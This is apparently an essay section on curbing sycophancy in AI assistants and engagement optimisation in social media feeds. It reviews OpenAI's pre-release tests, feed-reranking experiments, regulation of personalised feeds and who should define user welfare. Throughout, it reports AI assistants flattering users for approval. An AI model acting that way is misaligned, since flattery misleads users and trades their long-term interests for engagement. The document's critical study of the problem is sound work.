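Developers can also target sycophancy directly. OpenAI said it would refine its training and system prompts to steer ChatGPT away from sycophancy, and would add pre-release tests for it. It also committed to blocking a release over issues such as deception or personality even when A/B tests looked good, which addresses the mistake behind the April 2025 update. Neither of its two accounts gives figures for how much these measures reduced sycophancy.

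Wei and colleagues report the clearest numbers. Their penalties more than halved the simulated prosecutor's unacceptable strategies, but this doesn't show that the same penalties would make an assistant more candid with a user who wants praise.

A less sycophantic assistant may also lose customers. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose among three styles, participants preferred the sycophantic one. Similarly, Moehring and colleagues report that people given a chronological social media feed tend to use the platform less and to switch back if they can.

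But people do not always prefer a feed that is optimized for engagement. In a two-month trial on the social network Bluesky, researchers limited the influence of the few extreme users who write a disproportionate share of toxic posts. According to Northwestern University (2026), people with this feed saw less toxic content and, after the election, reported enjoying Bluesky more than people with the engagement-based feed. Bluesky's users lean to the left, so the result may not hold elsewhere. A chronological feed is a poor substitute for one designed to serve people well. It favors people who post most often, and studies have found that it can increase exposure to abuse and untrustworthy content.

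Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) reordered people's social media feeds in real time for ten days and found that changing their exposure to partisan hostility changed how they felt about political opponents (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*). Similar software could let people try a candid and a flattering version of the same assistant for a month each and then choose which to keep. Asking them again three months later would show whether they stood by the choice.

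### Laws on personalised and addictive feeds

Companies have little reason to adopt a remedy that loses them users unless their competitors must adopt it too, which is the main argument for regulation. Most of the laws that Moehring and colleagues reviewed in March 2025 restrict personalisation, require disclosure or protect children.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a version of each recommender that is "not based on profiling". This version is usually chronological or otherwise unpersonalised. It is often hard to find, and few people use it. The Act also requires platforms to explain how their recommenders work. Moehring and colleagues found that only TikTok and Snap disclosed anything about how they weighted different signals, and both gave engagement the most weight. No platform disclosed how it judged the success of its recommender or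 the team behind it.

In the United States, New York and California passed laws that limit the use of children's personal data in feeds. Companies have challenged many state laws as violations of free speech, but in late 2024 a federal court let California's restrictions on feeds take effect while blocking other parts of the law. The court distinguished algorithms that express a point of view, such as those used to choose which posts to remove, from functional ones, such as those that maximise time spent. This distinction could matter for AI assistants, since a rule against maximising conversation length would not restrict what an assistant may say.

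Minnesota's 2024 law addresses the lack of public evidence more directly. It requires platforms to disclose how they weigh content quality and users' stated preferences against engagement, and to report experiments on more than 1,000 users, including any negative effects.

Platforms could comply with such laws without improving anyone's life. Restricting the use of personal data might make a feed less compelling, or only less relevant. Because states act at different times, researchers could study the effects by comparing teenagers' sleep and well-being in New York and a neighbouring state before and after a law takes effect.

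Rules written for feeds also fit companion chatbots poorly. A feed can still show recent posts without using personal data, but a companion chatbot that stores nothing about its user loses much of its value to that user. Limits on features designed to prolong conversations would suit chatbots better, as would long-term holdout experiments with published results.

### Who decides what is good for users

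Every remedy that looks beyond people's immediate reactions faces the objection that designers will impose their own idea of a good life. Someone may know that an assistant flatters her and still want it to, because nobody else has been kind to her that day. Denton and colleagues acknowledge the problem and add that standards of well-being differ between cultures. They ask developers to state whose welfare they are optimising, over what period and by which values. A developer could also claim to protect users' welfare while steering them away from politics because calm users are more profitable.

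A partial reply is that optimising for engagement isn't neutral either, because it can favour people's impulses over their considered preferences, as in the model by Kleinberg and his co-authors. A designer therefore has to take some view of what people want, but the designer's view of their welfare could still be wrong.

User choice is a better safeguard. Moehring and colleagues want every platform to offer several recommenders, at least one designed for long-term value, and to honour what people say they want to see or avoid. OpenAI has similarly promised a choice of personalities for ChatGPT. But most people leave the settings alone, so they get the default. Existing controls on social media often seem to have little effect even for people who use them. Platforms could ask users to choose at sign-up and again after major updates, when the question is hard to miss. For children, Moehring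 and colleagues would make the long-term version the default, and would require an unpersonalised feed where a platform doesn't know what benefits them.

Small groups of users could instead study the options in depth and recommend a default design for everyone, as the Knight-Georgetown Institute suggests. OpenAI has said it is exploring "democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's default behaviour. A panel of users has time to hear from people the product has harmed, unlike someone clicking a thumbs-up. But it could easily leave out the people most at risk. If 2% of users reward harmful answers, a random panel of 100 would include two of them on average, and has about a 13% chance of including none. The organisers would need to deliberately recruit more of these users, and to let individuals depart from the panel's default where that harms nobody else.
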